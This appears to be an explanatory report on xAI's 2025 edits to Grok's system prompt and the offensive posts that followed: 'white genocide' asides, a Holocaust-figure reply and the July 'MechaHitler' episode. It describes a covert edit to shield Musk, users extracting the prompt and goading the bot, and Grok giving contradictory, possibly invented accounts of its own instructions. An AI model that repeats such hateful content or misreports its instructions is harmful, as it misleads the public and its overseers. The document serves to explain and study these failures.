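# xAI's 2025 changes to Grok's system prompt and their effects on its political output

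## What is a system prompt, and how does Grok get its instructions?

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the written instructions behind Grok, the chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok answered questions that day about a baseball player's pay and a streaming service's new name with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, and that it stopped within a few hours.

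Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company launched its chatbot, Grok, that November. In March 2025 xAI also took over X, so one company ran both the model and the platform where Grok posts. The company was called xAI throughout 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026, and it became SpaceXAI that July and SpaceX Super Intelligence that October.

The instructions that changed in May are a system prompt. The provider writes this text to set out how a chatbot should behave, and the chatbot receives it before the user's message. Platformer notes that Drew Breunig went through the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found many passages that looked like quick fixes. One states that Donald Trump is president, because Claude's knowledge stopped at October 2024.

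### How a model turns text into an answer

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula with a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part is the weights, the numbers that training has settled; the first Grok had 314 billion of them. The variable part is the context, which is everything the model receives before answering: system prompt, user message, earlier posts in the thread, search results. From the two together the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the formula again until the answer is complete. In symbols, each step draws from

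p(next token | context; weights)

Editing the system prompt changes the model's context, while training changes its weights. Both affect the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, so someone who sees only the answers often cannot tell whether the prompt or the weights changed.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions and shapes its usual manner and judgments. Developers do this with example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate highly.

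Base models and chatbots respond differently to political tests. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) tested 24 chatbots, including Grok, and five base models on 11 political orientation questionnaires. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were unusable, compared with 11% of the chatbots'. Most of the questionnaires placed the chatbots left of centre. The base models showed no such lean, but their answers were so incoherent that David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, calls their results inconclusive.

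Post-training is also why system prompts work. A base model treats "Be balanced and neutral" as text to continue, while a post-trained model has learned from many examples to follow such instructions. How readily a model follows a prompt therefore depends on its weights, and two models can respond quite differently to the same instruction.

### Inside one @grok reply

People call the bot by writing "@grok" in a post. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 7.1 million such posts in the last seven days of August 2025 and found that Grok replied to about 62% of requests over a three-month period. Those figures suggest more than 600,000 public replies a day, and a change to the bot's prompt could affect any of them.

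Take an invented case. A post claims that violent crime in some city doubled last year, a second user disputes it, and a third tags @grok to ask who is right. Roughly, these pieces then come together:

- System prompt, from xAI: reply to a query on X, be balanced and neutral, stay within 750 characters, do not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".
- Thread: the original post and the reply disputing it.
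- Search results: police figures, a couple of news stories, some posts from X.
- User question: which of the two is right?
- Answer: a few sentences, which the model generates from the four items above and the bot posts publicly.

In May 2025, xAI published the instructions in the first item, and Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) reproduced them on a Chinese developer site. The actual template is more complicated than the list. It has one slot for the user's query and another for an "analysis" of the post, prepared in an earlier step. It describes that material as "a first-pass internet search" whose results are "NOT your beliefs". The thread and the search results have therefore probably been partly processed before they reach the final step. The file does not include any instructions for that earlier step.

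xAI writes only the first of the four inputs. Users supply the thread and the question, and search results can change from hour to hour. Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of interactions as fact-checking and found these more common deep in a thread, where people may well already be arguing before anyone calls on Grok.

The inputs also interact, so a system prompt that is harmless under one post could be dangerous under another. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the @grok account partly blamed a July 2025 failure on instructions to match the tone and context of the post. Those instructions led the bot to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones.

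### Three products, three sets of instructions

People use Grok in three main ways. The @grok bot replies publicly on X. The Grok app, also available on the web and inside X, is for private conversations. The API, or developer interface, lets other companies build the model into their own software and does not use the public bot's system prompt.

The bot and the app have separate prompt files. In the May 2025 versions that Volcengine copied, the app's file mostly covers tools, memory and subscription plans, and has no line about politics or the media. The line about mainstream authority is in the bot's file. A button on X that explains a post has its own template, with an instruction to give "truthful and based insights" ("based" is slang that Platformer glosses as "least compromised by liberal dogma"). Editing the bot's file doesn't change the others. The app's file also has empty slots,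 including one labelled "dynamic_prompt", that xAI's software can fill with more text, so the app's full instructions may differ from the published ones.

The July failure showed the same separation. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that xAI froze the bot's account while people could still talk to Grok privately. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist antisemitic posts*, the company blamed a change to code "upstream of the @grok bot", which it called "independent of the underlying language model".

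The API is the most useful of the three for testing. New York Times reporters used it to approximate earlier versions of the public bot by sending political questions with xAI's old system prompts attached. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the work. The approximation is imperfect because the live bot also had threads and search results to work from, and it may have run on a different version of the model. Each of these differences is a possible confound, a second change that could explain the same result.

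### Editing a prompt and retraining a model

One person with access to the file can edit a system prompt. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt because "they thought it would help", according to xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin, who said the company reversed the change once users pointed it out (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI had a review process for such changes, but it admitted after the May incident that someone had bypassed it.

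New text in the system prompt applies from the first reply after it goes live. An edit takes time to write and a little extra computing to process the added words in each conversation. Putting the old text back reverses the edit but doesn't remove replies already posted. In May, somebody had to delete many of those separately.

Retraining a model takes more work than editing its system prompt. A team has to gather or write training examples, run the training on specialised chips, then test and deploy the new weights. A small adjustment might take days, and a new model takes months. Undoing the change means going back to a saved copy of the old weights, which also loses any other improvements. Retraining affects every product that runs the new weights, including the API, and can change behaviour the team didn't mean to change.

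The gap is smaller for a narrow political adjustment. Rozado moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum by fine-tuning them on modest amounts of politically aligned text. Developers can also change a model's internal workings without retraining it. In 2024 Anthropic identified the features inside Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them. The resulting demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, worked the bridge into love stories and spending advice. This closely resembled Grok's fixation in May, but it took far more work than editing a text file. Platformer reports that two computer scientists, speaking to 404 Media about the May incident, said developers can change the system prompt if they want a very fast result and don't care what happens to the rest of the system.

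A short instruction can have wide effects. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people."

xAI was also interested in the slower route. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. About two weeks later the company added an instruction to the bot's prompt in much the same spirit. If any of the users' material had gone into the weights by then, the prompt cannot take all the credit, or all the blame, for what Grok posted next.

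### Values, and Grok's politics before 2025

When judging a prompt edit, a chatbot's "values" are best understood as the judgments it gives consistently across questions, wordings and prompts. Rozado partly measured these by asking each question in a fresh conversation, inside randomly chosen neutral wording, and giving each model each test ten times. The chatbots' scores typically varied by about 7% between runs, so their answers were fairly stable, at least under changes of wording. One changed answer is much weaker evidence of a change in values. It could come from chance, a different thread, new search results, or an instruction to recite a particular line that leaves the model's judgments on neighbouring questions unchanged. A bot that brings up South Africa in response to a question about baseball has followed an instruction, and its reply isn't evidence of how it would answer questions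 about taxes or abortion. A change in values should also appear on questions that the edit doesn't mention, and it should survive rewording. If the change disappears when the prompt is removed, the prompt altered the deployed product's behaviour but not the model's weights.

In 2023 Musk complained that developers were training ChatGPT to be politically correct, and he promised a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative. He also wanted Grok to be free of what he calls "woke" ideology. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained that an early version of Grok was giving him "woke" answers, Musk replied that it had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral.

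In December 2023 Rozado gave Grok the Political Compass, a test of more than 60 questions that scores people from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that Grok came out left-leaning and libertarian, much like ChatGPT, and if anything a little further left. According to the article, Musk thought the chart of the results exaggerated the situation, but wrote that "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

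Musk had a point about relying on a single questionnaire. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) attached "many caveats and qualifications" to its finding, including some about the tests themselves. Rozado's larger study used 11 tests, and most put the chatbots as a group left of centre. On the Political Compass, where zero is the centre, they averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social one. But most of the same models scored as centrist on the Nolan Test. The leftward lean therefore seems fairly secure, though its size depends a good deal on the test.

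Rozado's test of Grok may not have measured the model's default lean, meaning the direction of its answers when no instruction pushes them either way. xAI had no public API until October 2024, so Rozado presumably tested Grok through its web interface, with whatever system prompt xAI had in place there.

The cause of the lean is less clear. If internet text were the whole explanation, as Musk suggested, base models should lean left too. The five that Rozado tested did not, though they answered poorly and none was a Grok model. Post-training is the other obvious candidate. Musk also testified in 2026 that xAI had developed Grok partly by training it on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. That might explain some of the resemblance to ChatGPT, if xAI was already doing this in 2023. Under any of these explanations, the lean was in the model's weights, so a system prompt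 could counteract it but not remove it.

Rozado reported in *New results of state of the art LLMs* that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, scored closer to the centre on average across four tests. Such scores cannot separate the effects of new training from those of new instructions.

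## What happened when Grok's prompt was edited without approval in February and May 2025?

### February: two edits in Grok 3's first days

Some of Grok 3's first answers about Musk and Trump were hostile, even though its questionnaire scores may have moved towards the centre. Within days of its release in February 2025, users posted screenshots in which it named Trump or Musk when asked who deserved the death penalty. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that, in the same week, Grok also called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and listed Trump, Musk and Vladimir Putin as threats to the United States. The answers varied with the wording of the question, and users could also find examples of Grok defending both men.

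xAI's first remedy was a new line in the system prompt to stop Grok commenting on who should be executed. This edit was official. Igor Babuschkin called the answers a "really terrible and bad failure", according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, and the company promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Grok Grok*, notes that the line was absent on 20 February and present on 21 February. It covered the exact question that was going viral and failed on small rewordings of it. Even with the exact question, a user could get past the refusal by pushing lightly. The patch hid one answer without changing the judgment behind it.

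Two days later, users who got Grok to show its system prompt found the unapproved edit, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" when handling search results. xAI didn't block requests to see the prompt, which Babuschkin said was deliberate, so that people could see what the company was asking of Grok. The prompt did contain a line against revealing it, but Babuschkin said this was meant to stop Grok from volunteering its instructions in ordinary conversation. Mowshowitz was unconvinced, because a line allowing disclosure on request would have prevented that too.

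Babuschkin confirmed the edit and said xAI had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. He said the employee responsible had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk "was not involved at any point". In one post Babuschkin said the employee had acted without asking anyone for confirmation, but The Decoder also reports that reviewers missed the change before a larger update went live, which would mean that a review took place and failed.

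Mowshowitz gave xAI credit for admitting the change but thought the employee had understood the company's culture quite well. On this view, either someone guessed what Musk would want and did it, or the leadership demanded an immediate fix and no decent one was available. Both explanations are guesses. The criticism of xAI's process is stronger because, even in Babuschkin's account, a new employee could change what Grok told the public without a second person's approval.

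The instruction changed how Grok used sources but not what the model had learned in training. No one seems to have systematically measured Grok's answers while the instruction was in place. After it was removed, Nolan asked Grok the same questions other users had asked and got the reply that Musk "amplifies disinformation", so the edit had no visible lasting effect.

By April, though, Grok had become much more cautious. When The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 now answered that the question was difficult and inconclusive, even after rewordings and follow-up questions. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's later article *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that the company may have fine-tuned the model or adjusted its output probabilities. That is possible, but since two models with different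 weights shifted in the same direction, the cause could also be something they shared, such as the search tool or some unpublished text. When someone called for openness about these other controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

### 14 May: unrelated questions, one subject

The May edit concerned a subject on which Grok had just contradicted Musk. On 13 May Musk shared a video of a South African road lined with white crosses, commenting "So many crosses." The original poster had said that each cross stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether the claim was true, it identified the site as the Witkruis Monument and said the crosses commemorate killed farmers of any race, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* recounts.

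Grok was right in this exchange. There is no genocide of white people in South Africa. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, cite police data suggesting that farm attacks affect every racial group and that theft motivates the vast majority. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil rights group, which found that white South Africans, who make up roughly 9% of the population, were underrepresented among murder victims. In 2025 a South African High Court called the idea of a white genocide "imagined". Farm murders happen, and the lobby group AfriForum says that race is often the motive. The claim was politically charged that week because the first white South Africans granted refugee status by Trump were arriving in the United States.

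The edit went in at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the next morning. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the results, and both Gizmodo and the broadcaster CNBC reproduced them. Three of the replies give a fair idea of the pattern:

- A baseball podcast asked about the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, who plays shortstop for the Baltimore Orioles. Grok gave a figure, then moved to "the South African context" and the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" ("Boer" is a word for white Afrikaner farmers).
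- Someone asked for a post by Pope Leo XIV in the language of the video game Fortnite. Grok obliged, with advice to "avoid Tilted Towers chaos", and then turned to farm attacks.
- A user posted a video of a kitten playing with drops of water in a sink. According to DiResta (2025), in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, Grok replied with a lecture on white genocide that also stressed how contentious the claim was.

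404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* found that Grok would explain white genocide in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character. The replies stopped a few hours later, and many disappeared from X. When Nolan and Smith asked Grok directly on Thursday, it called white genocide a "widely debunked claim".

Nobody has said how many replies the May edit affected. If traffic that month was similar to the August level that Mei and colleagues recorded, Grok was posting about 25,000 replies an hour. The surviving screenshots are a tiny sample of these, and users chose them because they were strange.

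### Why South Africa came up under a baseball question

A model receives its whole system prompt with every question, because no separate filter removes the irrelevant lines. An instruction about South Africa therefore precedes a question about a shortstop as well as one about farm murders.

The model then has to infer from the text when the instruction applies. Post-training usually makes it good at this. Anthropic's line about who is president doesn't make Claude name the president in a recipe, because the line supplies a fact without instructing Claude to state it. An order to present a certain view is harder to set aside. If it lacks a condition such as "when a user asks about South Africa", nothing in the text clearly exempts questions about baseball, and post-training has trained the model to treat the provider's orders as binding.

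Many replies answered the user's question properly and then turned to South Africa, probably because the model generates text one token at a time. The reply starts with the answer because the user's question is specific. After the baseball statistics, the most probable next token would normally be the one that ends the message, but an instruction in the context that the reply hasn't yet followed makes a new sentence starting with "Regarding" more likely. Once the reply includes "Regarding the South African context", almost any plausible continuation is about South Africa.

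Continuing a thread could make Grok more likely to keep bringing up South Africa. The Decoder cites CNBC's finding that Grok apologised when users complained, then immediately returned to the subject. By then, the context contained the original instruction, a paragraph about South Africa and a complaint that mentioned it again.

This account is based on how language models generally work, because xAI did not release the edited prompt and no outsider could rerun the bot with it. Speaking generally after a later failure, the academic Patrick Hall said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. A person given the same order would probably see that it wasn't meant for replies to unrelated posts, such as kitten videos.

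Before xAI explained the behaviour, the two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media suspected a prompt edit. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken far longer to make. His point about time is stronger, because irrelevant answers alone don't identify the cause. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech pointed out that a fine-tuned model can also learn a new pattern too well and apply it everywhere, and Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated answers without any prompt edit. Grok's behaviour appeared and vanished quickly, which does point to the prompt, and xAI's statement later confirmed it.

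Google had a related problem in February 2024. Its Gemini image generator produced Black Founding Fathers and a female pope, even when users asked for white Founding Fathers and male popes. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, infers that something between the request and the image was overriding what users wanted. Musk was among the loudest critics and accused Google of "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming".

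### What did the edit say?

The text of the February instruction is confirmed, because users extracted it and Babuschkin acknowledged it. The only sources for the wording of the May edit are xAI's description, that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and several versions that Grok itself produced.

The fullest of these versions is in a screenshot from Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, which Landymore reproduces in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*. In this text, which Grok presented as verbatim, xAI orders the bot to accept the "white genocide" story as true and to treat farm attacks and the "Kill the Boer" chant as racially motivated. The bot is to acknowledge that the issue is complex, but to reflect this view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated".

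If the text is genuine, its last clause explains the baseball replies, because the model was following its instructions. But Tufekci warned, with good reason, that Grok might have made the text up. A chatbot can copy out its system prompt, which is in its context, but it can also invent a convincing one, and readers can't tell from the reply which it has done. The @grok bot could also have drawn on its search results, which included posts by people speculating about its instructions. Landymore notes that in one such exchange Grok cited users' posts and press reports as evidence of tampering.

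Grok's explanations also contradicted each other. On Wednesday it told several users that it had been instructed to accept white genocide as real. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It later denied having that instruction and blamed badly weighted training data.

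These statements can be sorted roughly by when Grok made them. While the edit was live, the instruction may have been in Grok's context, so a reply that mentioned it might have been quoting real text. The most interesting replies are those that mentioned the instruction without anyone asking about it. By Thursday the bot was answering normally, and the edited text was presumably gone. When Nolan and Smith asked for an explanation, Grok produced a long, apologetic one claiming that the order had "conflicted with my core design". If xAI had already restored the old prompt, Grok can't have got this from the prompt, and a model has no memory of prompts from earlier conversations. The most likely source is what other people had written in the meantime.

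Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, thought the wording in Tufekci's screenshot was invented but that something like it had "basically happened". Because several replies referred to a "Post Analysis", Fraser proposed that the instruction had gone to a separate model that searches the web and X and passes notes to the bot. Under this theory, the notes kept raising white genocide, and the bot, whose own prompt had not changed, responded to them.

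Fraser's theory has some support from the slot for an "analysis" in the bot's published template, and it fits the tone of the replies. If the bot was given notes on South Africa and told that such notes are "NOT your beliefs", it might well write something like the reply TechCentral quotes from a thread about enterprise software, "I'm unsure about the South Africa claims, as evidence is conflicting." But xAI said the edit was to the "response bot's prompt", which more naturally means the final step. The company's wording could refer to either step, so the question remains open.

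### An instruction against what the model had learned

Grok's replies did not consistently support the claim that white farmers in South Africa were being systematically targeted. In reply to a question about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson, it wrote that official data attributed farm murders to "broader crime, not systematic targeting". When asked how often the streaming service HBO had changed its name, it wrote that courts and experts blamed general crime, then that it was "skeptical of both narratives". In some replies, it wrote that its instruction conflicted with the evidence.

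The edit may have controlled the subject of Grok's replies much more than their conclusions. The model had learned from its training text that courts and researchers reject the genocide claim, and a few lines of prompt didn't erase what it had learned. Guzdial made a similar point to 404 Media, saying it is "not actually easy" to make a language model spread one person's ideology quickly. Mowshowitz had argued much the same in February about Grok's answers about Musk. The judgment that Musk spread misinformation appeared in Grok's answers on many individual facts and posts, so a line in the prompt could hide it in a few responses without changing the rest.

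Grok's answers about the claim did change, however. Its remarks on Wednesday described the claim as "debated" and the truth as "murky". On Thursday, with the edit gone, its answer was that "no credible evidence" supported the claim. To a reader who knows nothing about South Africa, Wednesday's wording would make a debunked theory look like an open controversy, which might satisfy someone who wanted to promote it. The comparison is rough, because Wednesday's remarks were asides and Thursday's answer came from a direct question.

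Grok may have hedged because it was following its prompt, not resisting it. The instruction in Tufekci's screenshot includes acknowledging complexity, so a reply that presents two sides could be fairly compliant. Grok's ordinary prompt also called for balance and neutrality, and a model instructed both to be neutral and to take a side may well produce something in between. The public replies aren't enough to separate these explanations. Someone would have to run the same model many times with and without each line.

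Platformer drew the stronger lesson that chatbots ultimately express what their creators tell them to, whatever their training data contain. The May replies support only part of that. The edit made Grok raise the subject everywhere, but Grok kept giving evidence against the claim and sometimes told users about the instruction.

### The Holocaust reply

On 15 May a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. Grok gave the figure of six million but said it doubted this without primary evidence, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also condemned the genocide and called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. The primary evidence is extensive and includes Nazi Germany's own records and later demographic studies. The Guardian's *Musk's AI bot Grok blames 'programming error' for its Holocaust denial* (2025) notes that the US State Department considers it a form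 of Holocaust denial to minimise the number of victims in contradiction of reliable sources.

The usual explanation of this reply came from Grok itself. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's AI Bot Grok Claims 'Unauthorized Change' Led to Holocaust Denial* (2025) reports that on Friday Grok told a user that an unauthorised change on 14 May had made it "question mainstream narratives" and that xAI had corrected this by 15 May. In another post, Grok said xAI had blamed a rogue employee, but xAI's statement on the May edit does not use that phrase. Futurism quotes a third reply, in which Grok called its Holocaust answer "nuanced, not skeptical". xAI did not say whether the edit was responsible, and neither the company nor Musk answered The Guardian's questions.

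The Decoder thinks the edit could have caused Grok's statements about the Holocaust, because the temporary prompt reportedly also told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. A model given that instruction might apply it to the Holocaust even though the instruction's author had only South Africa in mind. But the report of this broader instruction comes from Grok's own account of its prompt, which has all the problems described above.

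The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that the edit caused the Holocaust reply. The South Africa replies stopped on Wednesday, and the Holocaust reply came on Thursday. A prompt has no effect once it is removed, so the edit could have caused the Holocaust reply only if xAI removed it in stages or part of the system kept using the edited text. Both are possible, but there is no evidence for either.

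The approved prompt is a simpler possible explanation. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report in The Verge, covered the files that xAI released after the incident. The @grok bot's regular instructions included the line about mainstream authority and also described the bot as "extremely skeptical". Such instructions might sometimes lead it to demand primary evidence for a figure that every mainstream authority accepts, even without an unauthorised edit.

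That explanation has a weakness too, because Grok told The Guardian on Sunday 18 May that the six million figure rested on "extensive historical evidence", and there is no sign that xAI had dropped the sceptical line by then. Perhaps the line produced the bad answer only occasionally, or only in certain threads. By Sunday the search results would also have been full of articles about Grok's mistake, which may have changed its answer. With a single reply to go on, the approved prompt looks like the better guess. That would be more troubling for xAI, because tighter control over who can edit the prompt would not have prevented the bad answer.

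### xAI's statement and the suspicion about Musk

xAI posted its explanation late on Thursday 15 May, after more than a day of ignoring reporters. The edit had "violated xAI's internal policies and core values", and whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. The company said that it had investigated the matter thoroughly and reversed the change. It promised extra checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed. It also undertook to publish Grok's system prompts.

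The statement gives the time of the edit almost to the minute but leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. xAI didn't name the person responsible, say what had happened to them, or explain how anyone had got around the review. It didn't name the "political topic", and it didn't publish the wording, so nobody could test whether the edit produces the replies. It also didn't say when it restored the old prompt, which would have helped settle the question about the Holocaust reply.

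xAI had now blamed an unapproved prompt edit twice in three months. In February an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and in May someone could still do so. Either xAI hadn't tightened its approval process in between, or the person who made the May edit had enough authority or access to ignore it.

Many people suspected Musk. He grew up in South Africa and had accused one of its major parties of promoting white genocide. The day before, he had posted about the crosses, and Grok had publicly corrected the claim. There was a loose precedent in 2023. After a Super Bowl post by President Biden got 29 million views and Musk's own got 9 million, Musk flew to the headquarters of Twitter (as X was then called) and demanded changes to the algorithm. Users soon saw a flood of his posts. Platformer and DiResta both remarked that Musk kept quiet about Grok's replies while continuing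 to post about South Africa.

The time of the edit, which prompted jokes about Musk's sleeping habits, is weak evidence of who made it. Musk was travelling in the Middle East with Trump, and Gizmodo worked out that 3:15 a.m. in California was 1:15 p.m. in Qatar, where Musk's plane landed that day, so the time rules out neither Musk nor an employee working late. Gizmodo also found it telling that xAI never said an employee had made the change. That is weak evidence too, because the same statement promised to stop "xAI employees" from editing the prompt without review, which suggests that one of them had.

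No document, witness or log connects Musk to the May edit. Gizmodo clearly suspects him but concedes that it has no proof, and it raises the possibility that someone at xAI saw Grok fact-check Musk and changed the prompt to help him. Mowshowitz offered the same explanation for the February edit. An employee who knew Musk's views and had access to the file could have made the change without an order from him. The evidence suggests that Musk had a motive, but anyone at the company who wanted to please him had much the same one.

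## What made Grok praise Hitler in July 2025?

On Tuesday 8 July, the @grok bot praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated stereotypes about Jews. Two recent changes to its instructions were then in effect. On Sunday, xAI had openly added a few lines to the bot's system prompt, which it had begun publishing after the South Africa replies in May. On Monday night, out of public view, a code update had accidentally switched a block of old instructions back on, according to the company.

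### From 4 July to 12 July

Musk had been unhappy with Grok for weeks. In June it told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. The US radio network NPR has reported that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that people should notice a difference.

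xAI made the public change two days later, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday 6 July, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, a report in The Verge. In one new line, xAI told Grok to seek out sources from all sides on current events and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In another, it wrote that Grok's response "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as they were "well substantiated". In a third, it told Grok not to mention these instructions unless someone asked directly.

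In Pacific time, which xAI uses in its own account, the main events ran as follows.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fri 4 July | Musk announces an improved Grok |
| Sun 6 July, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds the lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims to the published prompt |
| Mon 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A code update adds old instructions to the live bot |
| Tue 8 July, morning | xAI staff notice bad replies and start to investigate |
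| Tue 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |
| Tue 8 July, evening | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt |
| Wed 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant"; xAI launches Grok 4 |
| Sat 12 July | xAI apologises and blames the code update |

*Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, also from The Verge, found the "politically incorrect" line still in the published file on Tuesday afternoon, after Grok had stopped posting text. xAI deleted the line later, so nobody outside the company saw how Grok behaved with one set of instructions gone and the other still in place.

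### What Grok posted on 8 July

The best-known thread involved a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called children killed by floods at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok wrote that a woman in a screenshot of a video was the account's owner. NPR found what looks like the same video on TikTok from 2021, and the woman appears to have had no connection with the account.

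Grok then remarked on the surname with a catchphrase from an antisemitic meme. When users asked what it meant, Grok said the name was Ashkenazi Jewish and added a string of stereotypes. When someone asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it named Hitler. When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described the measures of the Holocaust, including camps, and recommended them for being total, as Czopek recounts.

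Grok called itself "MechaHitler", after a character from the video game *Wolfenstein*, with apparent pride, and later described this as "pure satire". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, while other users got it to write violent rape stories. It posted "truth ain't always comfy" in reply to people who objected.

At about 3 p.m. Pacific time, shortly before the shutdown, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". This is weak evidence that xAI had changed the model, since Grok's explanations of its own behaviour in May mixed guesses with things it had read.

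Nobody has published a count of the extremist replies, and they could have been rare. At the traffic that Mei and colleagues measured in August, Grok would have posted roughly 400,000 replies during the 16 hours that the code update was live. If one in 10,000 had been extremist, there would have been about 40 such posts, easily enough to attract widespread news coverage.

### Insults in Polish and Turkish

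Grok also abused politicians in other languages. Most of the Polish posts were about Donald Tusk, the pro-EU prime minister. Notes from Poland reports that one post, which called Tusk a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the EU, had more than 880,000 views before it disappeared. Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative opposition, regularly makes the same accusation. When a user asked for the story of a 1980s crisis in Tusk's marriage in the style of a gangster film, Grok insulted both Tusk and his wife.

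However, Grok attacked people on opposing political sides. It called Mateusz Morawiecki, a former PiS prime minister, a "smartass in a suit" who had got rich on EU funds. PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* lists offensive posts about Jarosław Kaczyński, Tusk's main adversary, and about Pope John Paul II. In Turkey, the authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan, to religious values and to Atatürk, the founder of the modern state. Atatürk's secular admirers and Erdoğan's religious supporters oppose each other politically.

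A push to the right alone could explain the posts about Tusk, but it doesn't easily explain the ones about Morawiecki or Erdoğan. A bot that takes its tone from the user could produce all of them. Grok's responses to different prompts about Tusk support that reading. Polskie Radio's *Musk pulls hateful X posts after AI chatbot lauds Hitler* (2025) says that Grok abused Tusk in response to provocative prompts. Under a neutral prompt, it attributed the "traitor" charge to right-wing media and pointed to hypocrisy on both sides.

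Soon afterward, a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's content, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, according to Malay Mail (2025). Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, alleged possible violations of the EU's Digital Services Act and said the country might consider blocking X. The Commission, which was already investigating X under that law, said only that it took the risks of generative AI "very seriously", according to The European Conservative's *Poland to Report X Chatbot to EU Over Antisemitism and Insults*.

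### The old instructions

xAI (2025) gave the fullest explanation in its statement of 12 July. The company apologised and said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought back instructions that it had retired. The text had eleven items. Some were practical rules, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. Others described Grok as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" that would "tell like it is" and was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Grok was also to be extremely sceptical and not defer blindly to mainstream authority. Finally, it was to work out the tone, context and language of the post, reflect them in its reply, and respond "just like a human".

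To find the cause, xAI says, it ran ablations. In an ablation, a tester removes one part of a system, runs it again and sees whether the behaviour changes. The company named three lines as the main culprits:

- the one about not being afraid to offend;
- the one about reflecting the post's tone and context;
- the one about replying like a human, being engaging and not repeating what the post already said.

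The lines xAI blamed do not include "maximally based", the phrase that sounds worst, or the line on scepticism. Some evidence from outside xAI supports leaving out the scepticism line. Nearly the same words were in the bot's approved prompt in May, when Grok produced a bad reply about the Holocaust death toll but is not reported to have praised Hitler.

xAI deleted the restored text and rewrote the surrounding code. It then tested the system on simulations of the threads that had set the bot off. It also said that it normally runs end-to-end tests, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, before connecting a new model to the bot. Those tests may not have covered this update, because the update changed the code around the model and left the model alone.

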